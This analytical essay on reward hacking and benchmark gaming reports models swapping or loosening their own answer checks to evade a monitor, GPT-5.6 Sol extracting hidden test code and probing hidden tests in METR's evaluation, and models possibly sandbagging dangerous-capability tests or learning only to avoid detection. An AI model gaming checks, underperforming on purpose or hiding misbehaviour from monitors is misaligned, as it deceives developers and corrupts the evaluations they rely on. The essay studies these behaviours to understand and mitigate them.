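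A worker can use a trick as soon as they hear about it, but reinforcement learning can only strengthen a trick that the model already produces in some of its attempts. The model's habits therefore matter as well as the grader's flaws. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* tested whether developers could use both to predict which flaws a model would exploit. Given one exploited and one unexploited pattern, the paper's measure of "exposure" ranked the exploited one higher 97% of the time. The grader's rate of wrongly accepting a pattern was right 94% of the time by itself, and the model's tendency to produce the pattern was right 85% of the time. The grader's general accuracy was right only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. The paper also cites a case in which models in training exploited a fairly accurate grader but not the less accurate one it was built from.

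### When faking pays

A model might face a hard coding task on which honest work succeeds 5% of the time. It could also fake a solution, for instance by writing a program that prints the answers the tests expect, but the grader catches 90% of fakes.

| | Attempts that score 1 | Average score, no penalty | Average score, penalty of 0.1 per detected fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 5% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
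| Faking | 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Training favours faking when there is no penalty, even though the grader catches 90% of it. A penalty of 0.1 each time faking is caught lowers its average score to 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.01, so training favours honest work. Any penalty above about 0.056 has this effect.

If the share of fakes that escape rises even slightly, from 10% to 14%, faking becomes worthwhile again despite the penalty. An easier task reduces the incentive to fake, because a model that succeeds honestly more than 10% of the time gains nothing on average by faking. Developers who train a model on tasks far beyond its ability therefore give it an incentive to cheat.

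In the earlier effort-and-gaming model, a principal with an easily gamed measure should pay less for each unit. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so halving every score leaves the update unchanged. A developer who wants a weaker incentive has to stop training sooner or limit how far the model can move from its starting behaviour.

The example also assumes that fakes escape detection by chance. Suppose instead that the undetected fakes have something in common, such as loosening a test rather than deleting it. A model can learn to produce only that kind, which scores 1 every time. Raising the penalty to 1 or even 10 then makes no difference, because the grader never applies it to those fakes.

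### What a model does after a patch

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) built an experiment with a blind spot of this kind. They trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, on a puzzle in which it combines numbers to reach a target. Given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, for example, it should answer 3 × 5 + 7. The model submits code containing its answer and code that checks the answer, and it gets the full reward if the answer passes.

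The model writes its own check, so it can cheat by swapping the check for one that accepts anything, removing the rule that each number may be used only once, or substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor in the experiment caught every swapped check and nothing else.

The model cheated in 4.7% of attempts before reinforcement learning. After training without a countermeasure, it swapped the check in most attempts. When the researchers penalised attempts the monitor flagged, the model stopped swapping checks but removed the once-only rule in about 26% of attempts. The size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who relied on the monitor could have concluded that the cheating had stopped.

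Ward and colleagues chose the blind spot themselves, and compared separate training runs instead of changing the grader partway through one. The experiment therefore shows that a partial patch can redirect cheating, but not how often this happens when developers keep looking for new tricks. In a toy version, a very small model received extra reward for using "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" when it answered questions about colours, and the monitor missed "indeed". With a penalty, the model learned to use "indeed", for example by saying that a banana is indeed yellow.

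The researchers' remedy leaves the monitor's output out of the reward, so the model gets no extra reward for evading the monitor. When the monitor flags an attempt, the training program stores what the model learns from that attempt in a separate set of parameters, which the researchers delete after training. In the puzzle experiment, this reduced cheating of every kind to nearly zero, and the share of puzzles the model solved honestly rose about 16 percentage points above its starting level.

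Developers also patch real training systems, often by making a trick impossible instead of penalising it. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that were supposed to repair software but looked up the official repair in the project's version history. The developers deleted that history, along with spare copies of the finished code, and protected the test files from changes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes running each submission's tests in a separate environment so that a model can't tamper with them. An AI judge then checks the submissions that pass for cheating and gives a zero to any it identifies as a successful hack.

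One patch is sometimes enough to stop a model from gaming its grader. According to *Gaia2* (2026), a model in training learned to overwhelm an AI judge by filling its answers with complicated code. The developers added a check on the style of answers and report that this prevented further hacking. The experiment by Ward and colleagues is a reason to treat such reports with some caution, because developers can only report the hacking they notice.

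Other patches fail without anyone noticing. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) looked at coding tasks whose tests accepted wrong solutions. An AI model wrote additional tests, and an AI judge decided whether they blocked the known trick. The judge reported that seven tasks had been repaired, but only one had.

Repeated patching can also go on for a long time. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) uses one AI model to attack a grader and another to repair it, and each repair forces the attacker to find previously hidden tricks. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) simulated 100 rounds of patching rules such as those for pharmaceutical patents. Loopholes accumulated throughout, and later ones often used the same mechanism as earlier ones in a less obvious form. Many patches banned the visible wording of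 an exploit without fixing the flaw in the reward.

The job-training centres went through a similar cycle over two decades. Unlike the Department of Labor, an AI developer who discovers a trick late can go back to a copy of the model saved before it learned the trick, correct the grader, and train again.

### Cheating that spreads

Going back may be worthwhile even if the trick was harmless. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of whether reward hacking in its own production training leads to other misbehaviour. *Auditing Reward Hackability* summarises the research on this question as showing that hacking learned in production coding tasks "generalizes to broader misalignment". Ward and colleagues mention deception and sabotage of research among the possible results. A salesperson rewarded for shifting orders between quarters may also become less honest in general, but the reward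 doesn't directly change her character.

Inoculation prompting is a remedy that allows cheating during training but is meant to stop it from spreading. The developer tells the model in the prompt that a loophole exists and that it can use it. The aim is for the model to learn to cheat only when told it may. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested this on the number puzzle with two models. Both used the loophole in nearly all attempts during training, but hardly ever once the researchers removed the instruction. In Ward and colleagues' version of the puzzle, inoculation reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. They had prepared their model with examples that made it more likely to try cheating, which may explain some of the difference. When only half of the puzzles allowed cheating, inoculation worked about as well as their own method.

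### A test result that depends on how to count cheating

Developers use graders to test models as well as to train them, and a model may cheat on a test that nobody trained it on. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it used intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests.

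| How METR counts an attempt with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | not given |

Each method relies on an assumption about what the model could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have done the task but took an easier route, while counting it as success may overrate a model that couldn't have done it. Excluding these attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. It also makes the model look more capable than it is if the model cheated mainly on tasks it couldn't do.

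METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-run trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. (OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.)

METR also found it somewhat reassuring that the model cheated openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice more dangerous tendencies too. That is partly because OpenAI avoids training on the model's written reasoning, since such training could teach the model to hide its intentions. METR would worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might only have learned to avoid detection. The puzzle-solving model, which stopped using the one trick that its monitor could see, is a small example of this.

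### Is reward hacking inevitable?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that developers cannot eliminate reward hacking by patching it. They apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of an agent with several tasks to AI systems. The quality of an answer has many dimensions, the grader covers only some of them, and the system has limited computing power to divide among them all. Wang and Huang conclude that any system that responds to its grader will neglect what the grader leaves out, and they call this a "structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug".

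Suppose a model divides its effort between making a program correct, which the grader scores, and making it readable, which it doesn't. The developer values both equally. A share e of the model's effort produces quality √e in either one, so returns diminish. An even split gives the developer √0.5 + √0.5 = 1.41. Wang and Huang use a parameter λ for how far the score, rather than the developer's real aims, drives the model's behaviour. With λ = 0.5 and a score that gives correctness its true value, the model puts 80% of its effort into correctness, and the developer gets 1.34. With λ = 0.9, the model puts 99% into correctness, and the developer gets 1.09. Some loss is inevitable under these assumptions, but its size depends on how well training has instilled the developer's aims, and in these two cases it is 5% and 23%.

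The stated assumptions are also too weak for the proof. Wang and Huang assume that the grader reports fewer numbers than there are dimensions of quality, but they place no limit on how it calculates them. A grader that reported only the sum of correctness and readability would satisfy this assumption, yet a model trained on it would split its effort evenly between the two, with no distortion. Wang and Huang answer a similar objection by saying that a single score loses most of the information about quality. Although this is true, a model can improve without a separate score for each dimension, as long as the single score ranks answers as the developer would.

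The proof depends on the score giving no weight to some things the developer values. Most graders do leave something out, so the conclusion is often right. But these omissions are features of particular graders, not a consequence of finite evaluation, and a developer can improve a grader.

Wang and Huang also claim that the problem gets worse as models gain tools, because the number of possible interactions grows faster than the budget for checking them. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and 100 tools form 4,950. This growth is a problem if developers have to check each pair separately. A good test of the finished result can cover many pairs at once, though it may miss harmful side effects from the intermediate steps.

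Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected score can never lower the expected true value. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each equally valuable to its owner. If the score counts only the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, so the proxy is hackable. If the score counts the attic and the bedroom, no plan scores higher than another while cleaning fewer rooms.

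The score stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 and is worth 1. If the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, it scores 0.9, but its work is worth 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a system can choose any mixture of actions, a score that distinguishes between behaviours at all is unhackable only if it ranks every behaviour exactly as the true goal does. If the system has only a finite list of behaviours, there is always a score that distinguishes between some of them and is unhackable without matching the true goal's ranking exactly.

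The condition is strict, because a single badly ranked pair of behaviours makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never lead from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues trained simple programs on imperfect scores in small artificial worlds, such as grids and trees. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward fell when the program pursued the score too hard. That percentage depends on which worlds and scores the researchers chose, so it is weak evidence of how often language models cheat. But the experiments show that training on an imperfect score does not always lead to harm.

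Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a limited guarantee. They compare a trained system with a reference system on whose behaviour the score and the true reward have a correlation of r. Let P be the trained system's gain on the score, and D a measure of how far its behaviour has moved from the reference. With gains in standard deviations, the true gain is at least

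rP − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²).

If r = 0.8, P = 1 and D = 1.25, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the same gain on the score required a much larger change in behaviour, with D = 5, the lower bound falls to −0.4, so the system may have become worse. The guarantee also requires that the trained system never does anything the reference system would not have done, so it does not cover completely new tricks. The result still supports limiting how much a model's behaviour can change during training.

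### Changing the score before it does harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a developer who keeps changing the score, which none of the results above covers. Its example is a website that recommends content. The owner values ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being equally. These four compete for limited attention, so the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The owner tells the system to maximise revenue and engagement. The table shows one possible path, assuming that none of the four can fall below zero.

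| | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Score at its maximum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Raising the incomplete score helps at first, because the site has neglected revenue and engagement. Raising it past the balanced point reduces the total value, and by the time it reaches its maximum, the owner is worse off than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such losses have no limit if the qualities the score omits can get bad enough, provided that raising any one quality eventually takes away more value than it adds.

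The owner can avoid this by revising the score at regular intervals so that it always covers the qualities where a little more effort would add the most value. In the example, the owner starts with revenue and engagement and switches the system off when all four qualities are equal. Each step is guaranteed to improve the result only if the system dedicates any resources it frees by sacrificing one quality to another, and if it changes the site slowly compared with how often the owner revises the score. If the system could destroy value for a tiny gain in score, the owner would have to switch it off immediately.

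The owner also has to know which quality matters most at each moment. AI developers often use a grader because this is hard to judge. According to NeurIPS's meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), reviewers' concerns included how far the results apply to current real-world settings.

### Does the ratchet have a counterpart?

The system in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model doesn't take the next revision into account, so the owner can revise the score without making the system hold back. Ordinary reinforcement learning is much the same, because each update depends only on how the current grader scored the current attempts. This is like giving the next period a weight of zero in Weitzman's formula for the ratchet effect. The agent then responds to the full reward, however sharply the target rises afterwards.

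GRPO constantly resets the target because it compares each attempt with the model's current average. If one attempt in 16 passes, that pass gets a weight of 3.9, but if 15 pass, each gets only 0.26. A salesperson whose commission fell by more than nine tenths as she improved would soon learn to slow down, but a model doesn't, because the training program never counts the smaller later rewards against the success that led to them.

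When a developer keeps correcting a grader, the corrections may miss some tricks or lead the model to others, but they don't normally teach it to hide what it can do. The developer therefore avoids that half of the dilemma that employers face.

Training could still produce withholding if a single score covered both the good result and the harder target that followed. If a model ran a simulated shop for a year and each month's sales quota was based on the previous month's sales, it would score higher over the year by selling less in the early months. Training would favour this even if the model never reasoned about quotas.

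Otherwise, withholding requires a model that reasons about how people will use its scores. For example, a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills because it expects a high score to delay its release. Evaluations have found that models reason about how they are being tested. METR observed this in GPT-5.6 Sol, though the gaming it describes there is inflating scores, not withholding.

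AI agents that keep their memory from one task to the next could make the ratchet effect more likely. Su proposes giving such agents more computing power and wider permissions when their verified record is good, and taking these away when it is bad. In Su's model, the agent works harder when it gives more weight to the future, and developers can increase that weight by preserving its memory and identity. But an agent that gives weight to its future permissions could also give weight to its future targets, and would then have a reason to hold back if the developer based those targets on its recent results. Su tested the long-term scheme only in a simulation, where it reduced the rate of gaming from 33% to 12%. Su programmed the simulated agents to respond to incentives, so the result can't show whether a real model would work harder, hold back or ignore the scheme.

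## AI developers rewarded by benchmarks, leaderboards and outcome contracts

A developer can foresee how others will react to its model's scores, whereas a model in training usually can't foresee how its developer will revise the grader. The developer also has a lot of money at stake. A high rank on a public test gets a new model into the news and may win customers and investors. Some tests carry cash prizes, and some contracts pay for each result a model delivers. The revenue from a higher rank is hard to estimate because companies often launch a model, change its price and advertise it at the same time.

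A developer is the principal when it trains a model but becomes the agent when others judge the result. In most of the earlier cases, the party that paid for a result also chose the measure, but with AI benchmarks a different party usually chooses it. A customer who picks a model by its rank can't change how the ranking works and can only stop relying on it.

### Twenty-seven private entries

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, is a website where visitors type a request, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores. On its scale, the chance that a model with score A beats one with score B, leaving out ties, is

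1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 17 points means winning about 52%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million of these contests and 243 models. They found that some companies tested many unreleased models on the site under false names and then published the score of only one. Meta had 27 such private variants there in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models in the spring of 2025, or 43 including those on the site's separate image ranking. Google had 10. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories.

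Testing many variants can raise the published score even if all of them are equally good. Suppose chance moves each variant's measured score by a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of two will exceed the true score by about 6 points on average, the best of ten by 15, and the best of 27 by 20.

Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of a model made by Cohere, where many of them worked. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the two margins of error overlap, so the difference is noise. That is correct, but a company that can publish only the higher score still benefits from the noise.

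The researchers' simulation is less convincing. The paper says in one place that testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. LMArena points out that the size of the gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants differ. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says even this disappears as new visitors vote on the released model.

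New votes correct for luck but not for a real difference in how much visitors like each variant. When Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, both strong candidates for release, one scored 1,097 and the other 1,059, with nine models in between. A company that tests 27 versions can find the one Arena's voters like best, and that version will keep its lead however many new votes are collected. LMArena describes this as helping companies identify their best models. That description is fair if voters' taste matches what customers need. If voters prefer a chatty, flattering answer and customers need a correct one, the company has only found the version that scores best on Arena.

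Private tests also give developers data, since each variant collects visitors' requests. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data on the site, while 83 models with downloadable parameters together received less than a third. They also trained a model on varying amounts of this data. With more of it, the model's success rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions graded by an AI judge, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but there was little benefit on other tasks.

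LMArena replied that ArenaHard is not the same as the Arena. Singh and colleagues note that scores on the two have a correlation of 98.6%, but a correlation among models that weren't trained this way may not hold once developers start doing so, as in the job-training centres. The experiment shows that a developer can train a model to suit this kind of question, but not how many Arena points the training would bring or that any particular company did it.

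The two sides also disagree about whether the private tests were secret. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, had published rules in March 2024 that let a company test an unreleased model anonymously and withdraw it. Singh and colleagues call the testing of many variants at once an unstated policy. LMArena denies this, but promises in the same reply to "explicitly state" in future rules that companies may test multiple variants. So the public had been told about private testing, but apparently not that a company could enter 27 versions.

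Neither side is disinterested. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena says it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models that year, more than it had tested for OpenAI or xAI. (The paper counts four on the main leaderboard and says Cohere entered them for this research.)

### The Llama 4 that ranked high was not the one Meta released

When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1,417 on LMArena. The version people could download was different. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests between models and said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters, according to a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI. LMArena also added the downloadable version to the ranking. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind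 in benchmark rankings* reports that it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all older models.

This is close to a controlled comparison, because both versions came from the same company at the same time and voters on the same site rated them. A large part of the advertised score came from customisation that buyers of the released model did not get.

It is harder to say whether Meta broke a rule. Despite its headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had entered the model with "Experimental" in its name. A reader of the launch announcement could have noticed the word but would have had no reason to expect such a large difference.

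Some critics made the more serious charge that Meta had trained its models on questions from other tests. A Meta executive replied that this was "simply not true and we would never do that" (Fortune, 2026). Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving to found his own company and was openly critical of Meta, so he is not a neutral witness. But his account fits what LMArena's voters had already shown, and it doesn't contradict the denial, because a company can choose the most suitable model for each test without having trained any of them on the answers.

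It is documented that Meta entered the 27 private variants, but nobody outside Meta and LMArena has published their scores. It is reasonable to infer that Meta then chose the highest scorer for its announcement, but this is not documented.

### What Arena changed

Arena has revised its rules several times since.

| Rules | Main provisions on unreleased models |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | A company may test a model anonymously and withdraw it. |
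| September 2025 | A company may test several variants. If the votes date from before the release, the score is preliminary until enough new ones arrive. |
| April 2026 | A company that wants a score on launch day must confirm in writing that it will release the same model that it tested, and must release it within two weeks. |

The requirement to release the same model directly addresses the Llama 4 problem, but it was still missing from the rules that LMArena (2025) published in September, five months after the episode. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site removes a model found to differ from the tested one, and a company can no longer stop the test of a public model once it has begun. The April rules still let a company choose a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that can make a model more appealing to voters. A later version, Arena's *Live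 and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, omits the sentence allowing this.

These are revisions of the harmless kind, since they close off tricks without penalising a better model.

But Arena has not adopted the first two recommendations by Singh and colleagues, which were to publish every score and to limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time. Companies can still test several variants and withhold the weaker results. Willison was disappointed that the operators' reply did not address this, because allowing it encourages companies to game the ranking and hides useful evidence about how well they are doing.

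Arena may have a financial reason to accommodate the companies it ranks, because some of them are also its customers. Its *FAQ* explains that it earns its money by selling evaluations to AI laboratories and other companies. The Next Web (2026) reports that this service, which began the previous September, reached annualised revenue of $30 million by December and about $100 million by June. No published evidence shows that Arena has relaxed a rule for a paying customer, and private testing began before the service did. Still, a limit of three variants would now restrict something close to what Arena sells.

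### A coding test with wrong answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each based on a real bug that was reported and later fixed in a public software project. The model is given the bug report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to fix the bug. It succeeds if its code passes hidden tests, most of which were written for the original fix.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the benchmark as a more reliable version of an earlier academic one. Three experts checked each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. Companies soon quoted scores on it whenever they launched a model.

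OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified eighteen months later. The best score had risen only six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) examines whether the models or the problems explain the slow progress. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found material flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

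In 49 of these, the tests required a detail that the report never mentioned. In one problem, a program must read a certain kind of annotation, and the tests fail any solution that doesn't include a function named "get_annotation". In another 26, the tests checked for extra features. One of these describes a single fault in a mathematics library, but the original repair fixed three, and the tests cover all three. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

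The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked out because they gave a model trouble. But the 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full set of 500, so a perfect programmer who failed them all would score 83.6%. The best models were already within three points of that limit.

A model can pass a flawed problem if it has seen the answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score. The tests for one of them require a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description does not mention. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced a setting with that name.

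OpenAI then had one of its models question three others about the problems, varying its approach over 15 turns. The questioning model had the answers, so OpenAI used a second model to check that the first hadn't revealed them. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced parts of some repairs. Gemini gave one almost word for word when given only the problem's identification number. This establishes that each model had seen some of the problems in training, but not how many.

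SWE-bench Verified therefore suffered from two faults that people easily confuse with gaming.

| | What happens | Usual effect on the score | Evidence from SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The test rejects correct work | Too low | 82 problems with material flaws |
| Contamination | The model has met the problem or its solution in training | Too high | Models from three companies recited repairs |
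| Gaming | The developer raises the score without making the model more useful | Too high | None in OpenAI's audit |

Contamination can happen without anyone intending it. The problems come from public code that AI companies collect in bulk, and a company would have to make an effort to keep them out. One that suspects contamination and doesn't look for it gains from its own neglect, which is hard to tell from gaming. But proof of gaming would require evidence of a choice, such as a message or a data set built around the test, and the recited repairs are not evidence of that kind. (A model may also cheat within a test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's, without its developer wanting it to.)

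OpenAI helped make this benchmark, competed on it, and then declared it unfit. A company in that position could be tempted to retire a test once it stops scoring well. But readers can check the examples themselves, and one of the most damaging examples involves OpenAI's own model. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the benchmark independently, also labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

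OpenAI recommended that developers report scores on another set, SWE-bench Pro, instead. When it questioned models about that set, it found some contamination there too, but less, and no model could recite a complete repair. In July 2026, five months after endorsing SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI retracted that endorsement as well. The Department of Labor kept its first employment measures for most of a decade, but a benchmark built from public code can lose its value much faster. A developer may spend a year improving its score on a benchmark that people no longer cite by the end of that year.

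### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, reports that people can solve all the games. It keeps some of the games private, which makes it less likely that models have been trained on them.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on these games with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize ran both tests and reports them in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and it controls, among other things, what the model can remember from one move to the next. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter, which uses features OpenAI designed, the model also keeps its private reasoning, and the software condenses a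 long game into a summary.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness matters more than reasoning effort. Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at full effort. The best adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

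OpenAI had complained about the original harness in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, and then its oldest moves, so the model had to work out the game again each time. With both settings changed, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that a test should use the same settings as OpenAI's customers.

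ARC Prize now publishes both scores, but it still prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies because that harness is the same for everyone. ARC Prize doesn't say that OpenAI's complaint prompted it to publish both, though the timing makes that likely.

The model solves the games with either harness, so neither inflates the score. A business that plans to use Astra with OpenAI's own software learns more from the score with the adapter, but someone comparing Astra with a rival needs the Standard harness or an equally well-adapted one for the rival.

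Comparing a number from one column with a number from the other is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol spread widely, including in the site's own coverage. On the Standard harness alone, the score still improved enormously in a few months, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

ARC Prize's approval also helps the companies it tests. OpenAI's launch page for Astra quoted an ARC Prize representative calling it the best model they had ever tested. The praise seems sincere and the scores support it, but ARC Prize also benefits when such publicity leads people to take its test seriously.

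### Is a silent customer a satisfied one?

A benchmark score earns a developer money indirectly, whereas under an outcome contract the buyer pays for the measured result itself. The most common example is a fee for each customer enquiry that an AI system resolves without human help.

When a vendor charges per resolved conversation, its revenue depends on how "resolved" is defined. Intercom, which sells a customer-service system called Fin, has charged $0.99 per resolution. Its published definition counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer was satisfactory or leaves without asking for more help. Zendesk, a competitor, adopted a stricter test, in which an AI model is used to check, after three days without activity, whether the system dealt with the request. Salesforce needed no definition when it launched its own product in 2024, because it charged $2 per conversation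 whether or not the customer was helped.

Suppose a shop's AI system handles 1,000 conversations in a month. It helps 500 customers, 200 give up without saying so, and 300 ask for a person. If the shop pays $0.99 for each customer who doesn't ask for a person, it pays $693 for 700 resolutions. That is $1.39 for each customer the system helped.

The vendor could increase its income by making it harder to reach a person. If 100 of the 300 give up too, the bill rises to $792, although the system has helped no additional customers. The shop may not mind at first. If each conversation with its staff costs $5, it saves $500 in wages and pays only $99 more. It would lose money months later, if those customers shop elsewhere. The definition permits this, but the example does not describe anything Intercom has done. Vendors have a strong reason not to try it, because a shop can read the conversations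 and cancel.

Who can change the definition of an outcome matters as much as the definition itself. Vendors write the standard definitions in their pricing and help pages and can revise them for new contracts, though large clients can negotiate. Sierra, another vendor, agrees with each client on what counts as an outcome, which might be a resolved complaint or a customer persuaded not to cancel.

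The vendor's software usually counts the outcomes the client pays for. The client can check the conversations it is billed for, but the standard definitions don't provide for an outside auditor. An AI judge like Zendesk's is better than counting a customer's silence as success, but the vendor chooses and runs the judge, so it grades its own work. A client could test whether silence means satisfaction by counting how many of the silent customers phone the next day. The vendor may be unable to do this because it sees only its own part of the client's business.

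A price per resolution is also a piece rate, so it could produce a ratchet. If the vendor raises the share of resolved conversations from 50% to 70%, the client's bill goes up by 40%, and the client has a reason to ask for a lower price at renewal. A vendor that expected this might hold back an improvement. That seems unlikely, because vendors sell the same system to many clients and would lose some of them to a rival with a better one. It is more plausible when a vendor builds a system for a single large client.

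### A contract that depended on artificial general intelligence

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which began investing in OpenAI in 2019, offered the largest reward for reaching a vaguely defined result. Microsoft received rights to use OpenAI's technology, but only until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had achieved AGI.

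This arrangement gave OpenAI, the company being rewarded, control of the measure. Declaring AGI would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most valuable models, and the definition of AGI was loose enough for a determined board to argue that it had been met. OpenAI had presented the clause as a way to protect its mission by preventing any investor from owning such a powerful technology. The clause could do that and also give OpenAI bargaining power.

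In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI when it had systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profits. This test has little to do with general intelligence, but it is much harder to argue about. It also pushed the achievement of AGI so far into the future that Microsoft had less to fear from it.

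In October 2025 the companies announced new terms. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, and the declaration would affect fewer rights than before.

| Microsoft's right | When it would end under the October 2025 terms |
|---|---|
| Use of OpenAI's models and products | 2032, even if OpenAI reached AGI earlier |
| Use of OpenAI's confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came first |
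| A share of OpenAI's revenue | When the panel verified AGI, with payments spread over a longer time |

The outside panel makes a false declaration of AGI less likely to succeed, but the fixed date may matter more because it reduces the incentive to make one. OpenAI could no longer take its models away from Microsoft by declaring AGI, so both companies had less reason to dispute what counted as AGI.

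The revenue share was still a large stake, at 20% according to press reports. At that rate, if OpenAI's revenue were $50 billion a year, verification one year earlier would save it up to $10 billion, and a year's delay would be worth as much to Microsoft. Both companies would have an interest in who sat on the panel and what evidence it considered. In their announcement, they did not name the members or say how they would be chosen.

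The panel also would have had no accepted test to rely on. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this when Astra came within a tenth of a point of a perfect score. The panel could have looked at many such scores, but each would have raised the questions about harnesses, contamination and flawed problems that experts already argue about when much less money is at stake.

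OpenAI never declared AGI under the original clause. The clause shows what OpenAI could have gained by doing so, but not that it intended to. The public record of the negotiations is mostly reporting based on unnamed sources.

### Who holds the pen

A company can most easily game a measure that it defines itself, as with the original AGI clause and the standard definitions of a resolution. Yet neither has led to documented abuse, while the ranking run by Arena, an outside party, has. One reason is that people can catch a company gaming a public ranking. Voters' reaction to the downloadable Maverick exposed its difference from the ranked version within days, whereas a customer who says nothing leaves no such record. The lack of known cases is therefore less reassuring for resolutions than it would be for a leaderboard.

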